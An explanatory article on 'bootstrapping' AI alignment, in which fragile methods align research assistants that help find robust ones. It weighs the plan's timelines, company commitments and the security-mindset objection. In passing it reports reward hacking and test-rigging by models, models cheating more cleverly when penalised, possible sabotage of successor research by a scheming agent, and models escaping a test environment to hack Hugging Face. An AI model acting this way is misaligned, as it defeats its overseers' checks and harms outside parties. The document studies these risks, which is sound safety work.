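# Bootstrapping robust AI alignment from fragile methods

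## The plan, its steps and the terms it needs

In AI safety research, bootstrapping is a plan for aligning AI systems much more capable than people without starting from a method that is certain to work on them. Its supporters would use today's methods, which they agree are fragile, to build AI research assistants that people can trust enough to use. These assistants would then do much of the work of finding better methods, which developers would apply to the next, more capable systems.

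An AI system is aligned if it pursues what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is checking. Alignment concerns a system's motives, not its skill or morals. An aligned system may lack the ability to do what it is trying to do, and, as Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* points out, a system that faithfully helps a scammer run a phishing campaign is aligned with the scammer. Most of the difficulty lies in ensuring that a system stays aligned when nobody is checking, because developers see only how it behaves under observation. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) calls it crucial that future systems keep human values whether or not they believe that people are supervising them.

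### Methods that break

The standard example of a fragile method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on human approval. People mark which of the model's outputs they prefer, and training adjusts the model to produce more like those. This works well under ordinary conditions. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) reported that people preferred the outputs of InstructGPT, a model tuned this way, to those of an untuned model a hundred times larger. The tuning took about 20,000 hours of human feedback and less than 2% of the computing that OpenAI had used for GPT-3's initial training.

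The weakness is that the training rewards approval, and approval follows quality only while evaluators can tell good work from bad. Suppose a model summarises a long book for someone who has not read it. That person may rate a summary with an invented episode as highly as an accurate one, or higher if it reads better. If the training pushes hard enough for high ratings, the model will drift towards whatever earns them. OpenAI conceded in the same post that its models might learn to tell evaluators what they want to hear.

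A fragile method works in ordinary conditions but fails when something capable searches for the cases where it breaks. A hostile agent can do this on purpose, but an ordinary training process does much the same thing unintentionally, by trying many variations and keeping those that score well. Optimisation pressure is how hard a training process or an agent searches for whatever scores well, including errors that pass as successes. A robust method keeps working under this pressure and as systems become more capable. Surviving every known attack does not establish that a method is robust. People with a security mindset also want a reason to think that no attack works.

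OpenAI itself describes its present methods as somewhat fragile. Pachocki describes two families of them. In the first, an evaluator, usually itself an AI, rewards the model during training for following a written specification. He considers this very effective in the average case but liable to be brittle, since it depends on how well the training covered the situations that come up later. The second builds on the general knowledge the model gained in its initial training and steers it towards the well-behaved part of what it absorbed. This can fail under further optimisation pressure. A model that begins with aligned-seeming thoughts can, after enough training on very hard objectives, learn to bend those thoughts to serve the objective. The natural fix is to penalise the failures that come to light, but it is not dependable. Christiano (2026), one of the inventors of training on human feedback,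 argues in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* that models sometimes respond to penalties for cheating by cheating more cleverly.

Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the intended task, as when a coding model that cannot solve a problem rigs the tests. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that its model Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests on 45% of attempts at impossible coding tasks. Scheming means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. Under the paper's definition of scheming, a model can hack rewards occasionally without scheming. That definition is also broader than some older ones, which count only models that behave well in training in order to gain power afterwards.

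Much of the plan depends on people judging work they could not have done themselves. Scalable oversight refers to methods that let them do this, usually with AI help. For the book summary, a model might first summarise each chapter, so that the reader can check the book summary against the chapter summaries instead of the full text. OpenAI trained a model to write critical comments on its own summaries, and people who had the comments found 50% more flaws on average.

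Such help matters most on hard-to-supervise tasks, meaning tasks that lack clear criteria of success and on which human judgement errs systematically. Recognising a bus in a photograph is not such a task, because people do it reliably even though nobody can write down exact criteria for it. By contrast, experts disagree about how much an experiment on one model reveals about a different, more capable model, and they may all err in the same direction.

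### The loop

Bowkis and colleagues at the British government's AI Security Institute describe the plan as a loop. They aim to criticise the plan, but their model of it is fair and draws on proposals by its supporters. They treat AI development as a sequence of agents, or generations, numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, each more capable than the last. A round of the loop goes as follows.

1. Many copies of Agent N work alongside human researchers on the question of how to align Agent N+1.
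2. The agents and the researchers gather evidence about Agent N+1: how it behaves in tests, what is going on inside its network, how well the alignment techniques worked on weaker models.
3. From all of this they draw an overall safety assessment, an estimate of P(Agent N+1 is not scheming | evidence), the probability that the next agent is not scheming given everything they have found.
4. If the assessment is good enough, the developer deploys Agent N+1, which joins the workforce that studies Agent N+2.

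With each round people delegate a larger share of the research.

To be "good enough" in the fourth step, the assessment has to show low risk and be calibrated, which means that its probabilities match how things turn out. If a developer had many models, each assessed as 99% likely not to be scheming, then about one in a hundred of them should be scheming. A badly calibrated assessment can still show very low risk, and the developer would see only the low number. Bowkis and colleagues add that, because Agent N+1 will itself do alignment research, the assessment must also estimate whether people will be able to judge that research well enough to produce a calibrated assessment of Agent N+2.

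An overall safety assessment can be a structured argument (what engineers call a safety case), a risk report, or simply one person's judgement. Developers already make early versions. In a passage of its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* dated February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it believes its alignment assessments and monitoring are enough to make the case that the risk of catastrophic sabotage by its models is very low, though not negligible. People still make these overall judgements, with help from AI on individual parts.

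That division of labour would shift over the rounds. In the early stage that Bowkis and colleagues sketch, agents run experiments, build test environments and monitor other models, while people choose the targets and put the assessment together. Later the agents propose whole lines of research, invent the measures of success and increasingly write the assessments too. People would by then have roughly the role that a funding body has with the scientists it pays. The hand-off comes later still, at the point where people no longer play a meaningful part in ensuring that AI-made alignment research is sound and safe.

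Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, divides the agents' work into designing and running experiments, conceptual research on what alignment should mean and how to measure it, and direct work on making a particular system more aligned. He thinks experiments suit the abilities that AI agents are now acquiring. He counts the design of tests and benchmarks as conceptual work, although in current practice the same researchers design the tests and run the experiments, and the design is often the hardest part. The loop needs all three types, because direct work produces a better Agent N+1, experiments produce evidence about it, and only conceptual work can settle how much that evidence is worth. Conceptual work also has the most tasks that are hard to supervise. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*,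 deliberately chose easier tasks. They had AI agents work on failures that public benchmarks already measure, partly so that fixes could be judged by an objective benchmark rather than a fallible person.

The loop starts by assuming that Agent 0 is not scheming. No earlier trusted agent exists to help establish this, so people have to do it themselves with the fragile methods they have. Agent 0 doesn't have to be fully aligned, and an agent that occasionally hacks its rewards would still satisfy the assumption. This makes the plan easier to begin, but it also means that the first round of research may come from an agent known to misbehave. The plan also relies on the hope that if each agent is only a little more capable than the one before, its predecessor will be able to do the research needed to align it.

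Agent 0 need not be very good at research, since in the early rounds it mainly writes code and runs experiments. The first assistant, meaning the first AI system that can do alignment research as well as top human experts, may arrive some generations later. The plan's own supporters asked early on whether a system that capable could still be safe under fragile methods. OpenAI's 2022 list of limitations included the possibility that the least capable models able to help with alignment would already be too dangerous without proper alignment.

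The loop can fail visibly if Agent N and its human colleagues find no way to align Agent N+1. Critics worry more about failures that leave the assessment looking fine. An agent that is scheming after all could sabotage the research on its successor. Or the agents could be honest but make errors in their work that neither they nor the human reviewers catch, and the developer would then deploy a misaligned system in good faith. Bowkis and colleagues devote their paper to this last possibility.

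### Where the plan came from and who holds to it now

The phrase "bootstrapped alignment" was in use by 2021, and the plan was at first defended as a second-best option. A guarantee of alignment from the start would be much better, the argument went, because any AI that developers align by optimising for alignment will go wrong under enough optimisation. But nobody knew how to build an AI with such a guarantee, and others were racing ahead. The plan was therefore to build a weakly aligned AI, stop short of optimising it hard enough to cause a catastrophe, and use it to find the guarantee.

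In 2022 Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, proposed a more hopeful version of the idea, a "minimal viable product" for alignment. This would be a system aligned just well enough to speed up the research that would align more capable systems. He thought this was a more manageable goal than a complete solution. OpenAI adopted this approach in a post that August, which he wrote with two colleagues. The company considered a solution that scales indefinitely likely to be very difficult to find, so it would instead build a system that could make faster and better progress on alignment than people can. It hoped eventually to hand over almost all of the intellectual labour.

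*Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a new OpenAI team led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's co-founder and chief scientist. OpenAI gave the team 20% of the computing power it had secured to date and four years to solve the core technical problem. The goal was to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then run a very large number of copies of it. OpenAI said that current techniques would not scale to superintelligence. To align the first such researcher, the team planned to develop training signals for tasks that people find hard to judge, automate the search for bad behaviour and for problems inside the network, and test the whole procedure on models deliberately trained to be misaligned.

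OpenAI has since dissolved the team, well before the four years were up, but the plan has continued without it. Leike now leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic and, according to Transformer, remains hopeful about building a model that does alignment research as well as people do and that people trust to do it more than they trust themselves. He conceded in January 2026 that the field is still working "on easy mode", because current models are not really superhuman.

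Of the large developers, OpenAI is currently the most explicit about this plan. *Research acceleration* (September 2026) sets the company's goal of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The system would work under human supervision on both deep learning and alignment, since it "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher". On the same day, Pachocki included building it and "iterating with it on the alignment problem" in the first of OpenAI's three guiding aims. The company claims to have an automated research intern so far, which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction. This is some way short of the first assistant. OpenAI also admits that it does not yet know how to safely reach the point where aligned AI systems fully drive their own improvement.

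Anthropic's commitment to automating alignment research is clearer from its research than from its formal promises. In April, its *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) observed that frontier models were already contributing to the development of their successors, and asked whether they could also help to align them. By August, *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) held that automating alignment research was becoming more important for safety work to keep pace. The company read its results as "early positive signals" that agents could soon take on part of the alignment training itself. Its roadmap, as revised on 19 October 2026, does not list automated alignment research among its goals. In that revision the company retired its existing alignment goal while it reconsiders which goals would do the most good. Yet the roadmap also calls it plausible that,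 as soon as early 2027, the company's systems could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields that include AI. If that happens on schedule, Anthropic will have roughly the kind of assistants the plan calls for before it has published a plan for using them.

Google DeepMind has been less committed to automating alignment research. The Decoder reported that in its April 2025 safety paper, the company agreed that automation can speed up this research but wanted it as a supporting tool rather than the central goal, and contrasted its position with OpenAI's. That position is now more than a year and a half old, and DeepMind, like its two rivals, has since said that its models contribute to their own development.

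## Why fragile methods might need to hold only for a while

Supporters of bootstrapping think that today's alignment methods need to last only until AI assistants have helped to find better ones. The case for this has four premises:

1. An AI system can become useful for alignment research before it becomes able to cause a catastrophe.
2. At that level of ability, fragile methods keep the system aligned well enough to use.
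3. People can check the system's work, with AI help where they need it.
4. The work yields better methods before AI systems outgrow the old ones.

If all four are true, developers only have to align a research assistant with the methods available in 2026, not a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any person). Whether an AI becomes useful before it becomes dangerous depends on how much ability each requires, and the answer could be the same however fast AI develops. But the research also has to produce better methods in time, and it may take too long even if the assistants are honest and people check their work carefully.

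### Why an assistant might be easier to align

In 2022, Leike argued that people can solve only a small share of all possible problems, and that a permanent solution to alignment may not be among them. His minimal viable product, an AI assistant for alignment research, is a more modest goal. The assistant need not be smarter than the best human experts, because it can work faster than they do and try many approaches at once. It can work without access to the open internet, and it need not reveal everything it knows, as long as what it reveals is sometimes helpful. Leike also thought the field had more good ideas than people to pursue them. With an assistant, an organisation could spend money on computing power to get more alignment research done.

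Leike asked readers to imagine the best of 100 alignment ideas from a future language model, and then the best of a million, to show what parallel attempts might bring. But picking the best of a million ideas is a form of optimisation pressure, and a proposal with a flaw that no judge can see may well beat a sound one. Bowkis and colleagues expect the mistakes in automated research to cluster where human reviewers are least likely to catch them. Leike accepted that his plan depended on people being able to recognise a good proposal, with AI help if necessary. He argued that if they can't, they will also have trouble adopting good proposals from human researchers.

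*Could We Automate AI Alignment Research?*, an essay from the time of OpenAI's Superalignment team, argues that an AI research assistant has a simpler goal than an AI meant to make humanity happy. The assistant serves one small team, which can judge its results more easily. It could also be below human level in general while being very good at mathematics or at finding bugs. The essay is less hopeful about how much such an uneven system would achieve, because alignment draws on philosophy and economics as well as machine learning. It guesses that weak systems might double researchers' productivity but do little more. It also warns that if the assistant is as hard to align as a superintelligence, developers gain nothing by building it first and end up with two systems to align.

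In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a reason to expect useful systems to come before catastrophic ones. He thinks any AI able to take control from people could also do alignment research at the level of top human experts. A rogue AI would probably have to solve the alignment problem for itself at some point. So for some period before a loss of control, someone is likely to have an AI with the abilities of a first assistant. We can't tell from this argument how long that period would last, and it could be years or weeks.

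An AI with the right abilities also doesn't automatically use them for alignment research. Carlsmith points out that alignment is a young field with few examples of excellent work to train on and few experts to give feedback. Developers also have to do a lot of tedious work to make AI good at any particular job, and they may not do it for this one. Each month they spend on this after AI has the abilities leaves one less month for the research.

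How dangerous an assistant is also depends on how many copies are running. In the comments on *Could We Automate AI Alignment Research?*, the essayist was not very worried about this, because extra copies do more work but not much better work. A commenter answered that one human-level system working at human speed might find a serious, unknown software flaw every couple of months, while thousands of faster copies could read through the world's public code and find thousands. This is a good example because an attacker who wants many software flaws needs only more work of the same quality. Leike hoped that speed and large numbers would make assistants useful, but they would also make a misaligned workforce harder to contain.

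Recent experience suggests that the gap between useful and harmful may be narrow. Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* reports that OpenAI's models had escaped a controlled testing environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, before OpenAI announced its research intern. This was well short of a catastrophe, so it does not refute the premise, but a system that still needs close direction in its research can evidently do real damage.

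### What people could do unaided

Carlsmith also offers a more general argument. People trying to build an aligned superintelligence could do all the research themselves, or they could first build an assistant that does alignment research safely and at least as well as top human experts. An aligned superintelligence could do that research, so it would count as such an assistant. Weaker systems would probably count too, and they should be no harder to align. Building the assistant is therefore at most as hard as building the aligned superintelligence. Anyone who could build the superintelligence without AI help could also build the assistant, and would then have its help with the remaining research.

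So if the unaided route is feasible, the assisted route is too. The reverse may not be true, since people might be able to build the assistant but not the superintelligence. Carlsmith notes that everyone takes this kind of route for granted in ordinary AI development. They expect people to automate AI research step by step and let the automated researchers do the rest, rather than build a superintelligence by hand.

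This argument works well against someone who thinks that people could solve alignment alone but not with the help of assistants. It is much weaker support for starting with fragile methods. People who could align a superintelligence would have robust methods and could use them to build the assistant, but the argument doesn't cover people who have only fragile ones. They need the assistant to be much easier to align than a superintelligence, not just no harder. Carlsmith believes it is, because he expects superintelligent abilities to bring additional problems. He acknowledges that someone could instead think nearly all the difficulty lies in building the first assistant.

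The argument also leaves out time. If people could align a superintelligence in fifty years, the unaided route is open in Carlsmith's sense, even if building the first assistant would take forty of those years. He thinks the assisted route would be faster, but only under certain conditions. Building an AI to do a task makes sense when the task is hard, the AI would help a lot, and building it is significantly easier than doing the task yourself. Folding laundry doesn't meet these conditions, but he thinks alignment probably does. He also grants that an assistant that is more efficient than top researchers, but no better at the research itself, gives people only a speed-up, whose value depends on the deadline, and not a more fundamental advantage.

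Even if people could recognise a solution to alignment well enough to find one alone, they might not be able to judge an AI assistant's work on the problem. Carlsmith explains that researchers who read a colleague's paper usually have good evidence that the colleague was honestly trying to get things right. With an AI they may lack that evidence, so they have to learn more from the paper itself. He also cites a complaint by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about alignment, that people have argued for ten years over whether to believe Yudkowsky or Christiano and still can't work out who is right, even though, in Yudkowsky's view, both are honest. Similarly, a developer might build an assistant that is really aligned and be unable to tell it apart from one that only appears to be.

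The plan would be circular if building the first assistant required conceptual breakthroughs that only such an assistant could make. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that it doesn't. He thinks developers mostly need much more of the experimental research they are already doing, and enough judgement to combine the results into an accurate estimate of risk. Automated experimenters could do much of this, and could then test ways of checking harder work. For example, they could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data and see whether physicists from other specialities could reach those results with the model's help.

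Starting with fragile alignment methods and using them to develop robust ones is a plausible plan, but the evidence for it covers only easier cases. Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise, and they did not test whether the improvements last through extensive further training on other tasks.

### How long the window stays open

The main drawback of Leike's plan, which he identified himself, is that a system similar in design to his assistant might speed up AI progress more than it speeds up alignment, because experimental alignment researchers spend most of their time on the same work as other machine learning researchers. By the time an AI could contribute much to alignment, it might already be automating the development of more capable AI. Leike expected this to happen even without his assistant, and concluded that work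 on the assistant would not change the overall rate of AI progress. This answers the objection that the plan makes things worse, but it doesn't show that the plan would work, because faster progress makes the old methods fail sooner, whoever causes it.

OpenAI now plans for this overlap: its automated researcher is meant to do both kinds of work.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* estimates that the length of task AI can complete doubles about every four months. Suppose that this rate continues and that fragile methods fail three doublings after assistants become useful (a number invented for illustration), when models can do tasks eight times as long. Researchers then have 12 months to find better methods.

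Suppose also that assistants can do 80% of alignment research ten times as fast as people, while the other 20% still goes at the human pace. Amdahl's law, a rule that engineers use to work out how much a computer gains when only part of a job runs faster, gives the overall speed-up:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the work that assistants do, and s is how many times faster they do it. With p = 0.8 and s = 10, the speed-up is 1/(0.2 + 0.08), or about 3.6, so the field would do 43 months of work in 12. Most of that time would go on the fifth of the work that people still do, so even if the assistants did their part instantly, the speed-up would be only fivefold.

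Now suppose the same assistants also work on making AI more capable, and halve the doubling time to two months. Three doublings then take six months, and the field does only 21 months' worth of research before the methods fail. The gain has fallen by half, although the assistants are just as good. The table repeats the calculation for other shares of the work, with research measured in months at the human pace.

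| Share of alignment research done by assistants | Overall speed-up | Research done in a 12-month window | Research done in a 6-month window |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 12 months | 6 months |
| 50% | 1.8 | 22 months | 11 months |
| 80% | 3.6 | 43 months | 21 months |
| 90% | 5.3 | 63 months | 32 months |
| 99% | 9.2 | 110 months | 55 months |

The benefit depends on how much the assistants speed up alignment relative to capability. If they do only half of the alignment research and also halve the doubling time, the field gets 11 months' worth of research, compared with the 12 months' worth people would have done without automation. The assistants would have to do about 56% of the research to exceed 12 months' worth.

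Supporters can object that companies will automate capability research with or without alignment assistants. If so, the window shrinks to six months either way, and using the assistants raises the amount of alignment research done in it from six months' worth to 21. Carlsmith warns against a world in which fast AI labour improves capability while safety still depends on slow, scarce people.

A speed-up of 3.6 is far below what Leike once hoped for. *Could We Automate AI Alignment Research?* quotes him on assistants that do thousands of years' worth of work every week. By the essay's calculation, even one thousand years per week would require assistants to do about 99.998% of the tasks instantly. The essay gives a factor of 100 as more realistic, assuming a paper takes a person 100 hours to write and one hour to evaluate. If evaluation took twenty hours, the speed-up would drop to five. Slow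 checking can therefore use up the window even if it catches every error.

The illustration leaves out other things that matter. Some experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones, so extra copies of an assistant do not always save time. Nobody knows how many doublings the old methods will survive, but developers would have to replace them before they fail.

Estimates differ on how realistic it is that assistants would halve the doubling time. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research guesses that AI progress as a whole would double in speed if AI made research staff work about five times as fast. In a passage that Redwood quotes, Anthropic estimates that doubling the pace of progress would require a productivity gain roughly ten times the one it observes, which Redwood takes to mean about fortyfold.

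The 3.6-fold speed-up in the illustration would not halve the doubling time on either estimate. But assistants might well do a larger share of capability research than of alignment research, because much capability research has a clear number to improve, as Carlsmith observes. By Amdahl's law, assistants that did 89% of the work ten times as fast would reach Redwood's factor of five. If Anthropic is right, the window would shrink much less, and the case for bootstrapping would be considerably stronger.

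Progress has changed pace on this scale before. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on Epoch's index of AI capabilities began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024. Epoch notes that this roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning. A developer who had used the earlier trend to estimate the time left before AI reached a given score would have had about half as long as expected.

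### What companies report about the pace

OpenAI has had its March 2028 target for an automated researcher since October 2025. According to Engadget, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also said then that the company could plausibly have its research intern by September 2026, and OpenAI says it met that date. At one doubling every four months, the 18 months between the intern and the researcher contain four and a half doublings. If the window in the illustration opened with the intern, the methods would fail in September 2027, six months before the automated researcher is due. If it opens only with the researcher, they would last until March 2029. The intern's usefulness for alignment therefore matters a great deal.

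The intern's record so far is mixed. OpenAI reports that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. Its researchers are running more experiments, though they also have more computing power. But over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning is still a minimal part of what the agents write. In line with Amdahl's law, OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of its researchers' effort and hold back progress.

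Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out three measures: how much research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and where computing power goes. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports the first results. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. AI at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but it was not fully autonomous in any measured area.

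If Claude did that 26% ten times as fast as people and gave no other help, Amdahl's law would yield a speed-up of only 1.3. This underestimates the total speed-up because it ignores the work on which AI only collaborates. It may also be too high for alignment, because the 26% covers all of Anthropic's AI research. The increase in the share since February is more informative than its current level. At that rate, the share would rise further within any 12-month window, but assistants would not be doing 80% of the research on the first day, as the illustration supposed. If their share climbed steadily from 26% to 80% over the 12 months, the field would do about 25 months' worth of research, not 43. If the window also shrank to six months, the field would do about 12 months' worth, roughly what people alone would have done in the original 12.

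The companies do not claim that safety will keep up with capabilities. OpenAI writes that it "cannot assume that progress in alignment and safety will keep pace", and that more capable systems can become harder to monitor. Fortune (2026) reports that many AI safety experts fear self-improving AI systems could advance faster than people's ability to control them. Others hope that self-improvement will produce a breakthrough in alignment.

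### Whether companies would spend the labour on alignment

The argument so far assumes that companies will use their AI assistants for alignment research. Michael Dickens doubts this in *Why would AI companies use human-level AI to do alignment research?* He observes that AI companies already employ many human researchers, but only a small percentage of them work on alignment. If it would make sense to assign most human-level AIs to alignment, he argues, it should make sense to assign most human researchers to it today. Companies don't do this, so he expects them to use AI researchers as they use human ones, almost entirely to make AI more capable.

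Dickens does not believe that companies will put safety first later, though they might answer that current AI is not yet very dangerous and that they will change their priorities when it is. He argues that the company in second place will be at most a few months behind the leader, so the leader will always have a reason to keep going. In his view, a company that intends to put safety first at the critical moment should show it by doing so now. Even if companies carry out the plan as they describe it, he puts the chance that it ends in human extinction above 50%.

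A reply to Dickens disputes that companies would need to change their priorities. If a company that now spends 5% of its resources on alignment still spends 5% once it has human-level AI, that share will produce more work as its AI systems become more capable. That might be enough to keep up as the problem gets harder.

The reply gives two reasons why assistants might help alignment research even more than capability research. First, alignment may have a solution that keeps working as AI improves, whereas capability research looks more like an endless series of better algorithms. Second, alignment research is short of labour more than computing power, because some of it is pure theory. Assistants would supply that labour, while capability researchers would still have to wait for computers to run their experiments. The reply does not claim that the plan will succeed. It agrees that a pause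 of even a few years at roughly human-level AI would massively improve the situation, but says one is unlikely.

Anthropic's figures are relevant to this disagreement. Mint reports that in one week of July 2026, safety work used about 6% of the company's computing power for AI research and development, and about 12% of the portion used for AI-driven research. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that Anthropic considers these estimates conservative, and that measuring computing power understates safety work that relies more on people.

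These numbers largely support Dickens on how companies divide their resources. Even a company that emphasizes its concern for safety uses most of its computing power for other work, and "safety work" includes more than alignment research. The higher share in AI-driven research is some evidence against his prediction that companies will use AI researchers just as they use human ones. But one week at one company is very little evidence. The figures also don't show whether 6% or 12% is enough, which was the question in the reply to Dickens.

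Keeping pace with AI development may not be enough either. *Could We Automate AI Alignment Research?* considers a case where solving alignment and building human-level AI would each take ten years. If assistants cut the work on alignment to one year and leave AI development at ten, the world is probably safer. If they cut both to one year, the essay predicts a negative overall effect, because governments and regulators would have nine fewer years to prepare. It suggests that the alignment team could keep the assistant away from colleagues who would use it to advance capabilities. A company that builds one automated researcher for both purposes is not following this suggestion.

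### Other ways to get more time

The most straightforward alternative to bootstrapping is for people to do the alignment research themselves. *Could We Automate AI Alignment Research?* calls this perhaps the least risky and most feasible option, provided the problem is easy enough and human-level AI is far enough away. Carlsmith does not think anyone can count on either condition, and no one controls them.

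A second proposal is to improve the researchers, perhaps through biological enhancement, brain-computer interfaces or whole brain emulation (running a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer). Its main appeal is that enhanced people might have human values by default, so nobody would first need to give human-like values to an artificial mind. The essay describes emulation or enhancement as preferable in an ideal world, but predicts that human-level AI will arrive long before either.

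Biological enhancement is slow to develop, and Carlsmith adds that enhanced people would still think at biological speed. Emulated researchers could run much faster, and AI might help develop the technology, but he expects that even emulation would require a significant slowdown in AI development. Citing the philosopher Nick Bostrom, he also notes that emulation research could speed up AI that imitates the brain, and that the world would then have to get through one dangerous transition to emulations and another to AI.

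A pause or slowdown would directly provide more time, and a long enough one would allow for ordinary human research and even slow forms of enhancement. Carlsmith treats giving up on superintelligence as the extreme case. He worries about the prospects for a long global pause and thinks it unwise to rely on one. But he considers restraint extremely important even if the automation of alignment research succeeds, because a frantic research effort during an explosion in AI capability would be very dangerous.

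The illustration shows why the two go together. An extra month before the old methods fail adds one month of research if only people do the work, and 3.6 months if trustworthy assistants do 80% of the research. At that rate, a 12-month pause would add 43 months' worth of research. The pause would have to stop the training of more capable models while still letting the assistants run.

A slowdown has recently gained support inside the industry. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for government regulation and a broader slowdown. Altman also urged a slower pace, but he and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that companies would pace the technology safely on their own. President Donald Trump dismissed fears about AI's risks as "a hoax" and rejected new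 rules. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor the speed of its research, among other things, which would help verify a slowdown but would not cause one.

OpenAI's restrictions this summer show how a partial slowdown can shift work to other models. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. On 7 August it restricted work on its new model, Astra, because of early evidence that the model might have critical cyber capabilities. Over the following week, the computing power researchers used for reinforcement learning on models of Astra's class fell by a further 59.2%, but they used more on other models, which offset about 85% of the drop.

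The restrictions slowed work on the most capable model, where fragile methods are most likely to fail first, but did little to reduce the total amount of training and experimentation. OpenAI concludes that discussions about the pace of AI should also cover how best to use computing power that comes under new controls. If companies used that computing power for alignment research, a pause on one model could postpone the failure of the old methods and speed up the search for new ones.

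## The objection that the first step is the one most open to exploitation

Extra time helps only if the assistants use it to do sound research, which critics of bootstrapping doubt they would. They think developers would be relying on fragile methods for the work in which those methods are most likely to fail and people are least likely to notice. The objection comes from computer security, where designers assume that somebody will look for weak points in whatever they build.

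### The security mindset

In *The Security Mindset*, Schneier (2008), a security expert, recalls opening a toy ant farm with a friend. Instead of ants, the box held a card to mail to the manufacturer, which would then send some. His friend was surprised that ants could come by mail. Schneier was more interested that the company would send live ants to anyone he named. He thinks good engineering involves working out how to make things work, but good security specialists can't help looking for ways to make them fail. In his experience, this habit is far harder to teach than technical knowledge.

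Several readers replied that engineers think about failure all the time. Another reader agreed but pointed out that engineers mostly plan for failures that nobody is trying to cause. They ask what a building will do under excessive sideways force, or after a flood has changed the soil. Security specialists have to plan for an intelligent opponent who studies the building first.

Yudkowsky takes up the idea in *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017) and *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017), two fictional dialogues for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. A security specialist in the dialogues imagines a program that accepts one kilobyte of input, which allows about 10²⁴⁰⁰ different inputs. If 10¹⁰⁰ of them make the program misbehave, a random input has about one chance in 10²³⁰⁰ of being bad. Even at a billion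 random inputs per second, the program would run until the end of the universe without a fault. But someone who understands the program might still find a bad input by looking for it.

The specialist adds that the opponent's intelligence matters less than the selection pressure. Any strong selection for particular outcomes can push a system into states its designer never imagined, so the idea also applies to AI training, which involves a lot of selection but no opponent.

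Yudkowsky also distinguishes the security mindset from ordinary paranoia, which means imagining attacks and blocking each one. An ordinarily paranoid programmer who wants to protect a file of passwords will hide the file, encrypt it, and then hide the key. The computer can still reconstruct the passwords, so they are safe only if nobody tricks it into doing so. A better solution is to store only a one-way hash of each password, a scrambled form that the computer can check a password against but can't turn back into the password. The programmer then no longer has to assume that nobody will read the file, because a thief who copies it still can't log in with what it contains.

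He also gives an example from AI. Someone told him that an AI was unlikely to gain power very fast while it ran overnight. He replied that the system should measure its own improvement and, past some limit, suspend itself until a person has checked what happened, so that the programmer doesn't have to guess. If the measurement worked, the system would be safe however fast it improved.

People with this mindset also dislike failures that look harmless. Princeton CITP's *The Security Mindset and "Harmless Failures"* returns to the ants as an example, since a parcel of ordinary ants hardly seems dangerous. MIRI's dialogue quotes a worse case from the same blog. Companies sent email from invented addresses at donotreply.com, assuming replies would go nowhere. Then someone registered the domain and received the replies, along with bounced messages that included bank account statements and information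 about military bases in Iraq.

Supporters of bootstrapping accept a failure of this sort at the start, since they allow their first agent to hack its rewards occasionally as long as it isn't scheming. Someone with a security mindset would ask what that reward hacking could lead to once the agent is designing the tests for its successor. There is also no established practice to copy. In MIRI's second dialogue, the specialist says that the builder of a simple internet service can look up the usual defences and use standard software wherever possible, but the builder of a very novel system must invent the best practices as well.

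### The argument and its premises

Applied to the first step of bootstrapping, the objection runs as follows:

1. A fragile method fails when something capable searches for the cases where it breaks.
2. Useful alignment research requires a strong search, both in training the assistant and in the assistant's own work.
3. The results shape every later model. A flaw that enters here can pass to all of them, and a misaligned assistant has more to gain from this work than from any other.
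4. People are worst placed to correct errors here, because the work is hard to judge and no earlier trusted assistant exists to help.

Developers would therefore put their fragile methods under the greatest pressure where correction is weakest.

Much of the material for this argument is in Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*, a long list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone. He wrote it about a more drastic use of AI, a "pivotal act" that would stop anyone else from building a lethal system. He thinks no AI weak enough to be safe could carry out such an act. Some of his points apply better than others to alignment research. For instance, people can't inspect every consequence of a superhuman plan before carrying it out, but they can often test a research result before using it.

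His point about timing applies well here. He argues that developers can learn a lot from weak systems, but that some problems will appear only in systems that are already dangerous, and others will return after an early fix. His example is an AI that changes its behaviour to look more aligned than it is. If this problem appears about as early as a typical one, then about half of the alignment problems of superintelligence will first appear after it, when developers can no longer take good behaviour at face value. He says this estimate is a guess.

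Carlsmith explains why mistakes matter more here than in ordinary AI research. When reward hacking spoils an attempt to make AI more capable, the training run fails and researchers can try again, but they may not get another chance if it introduces a serious flaw into the case for deploying a powerful model.

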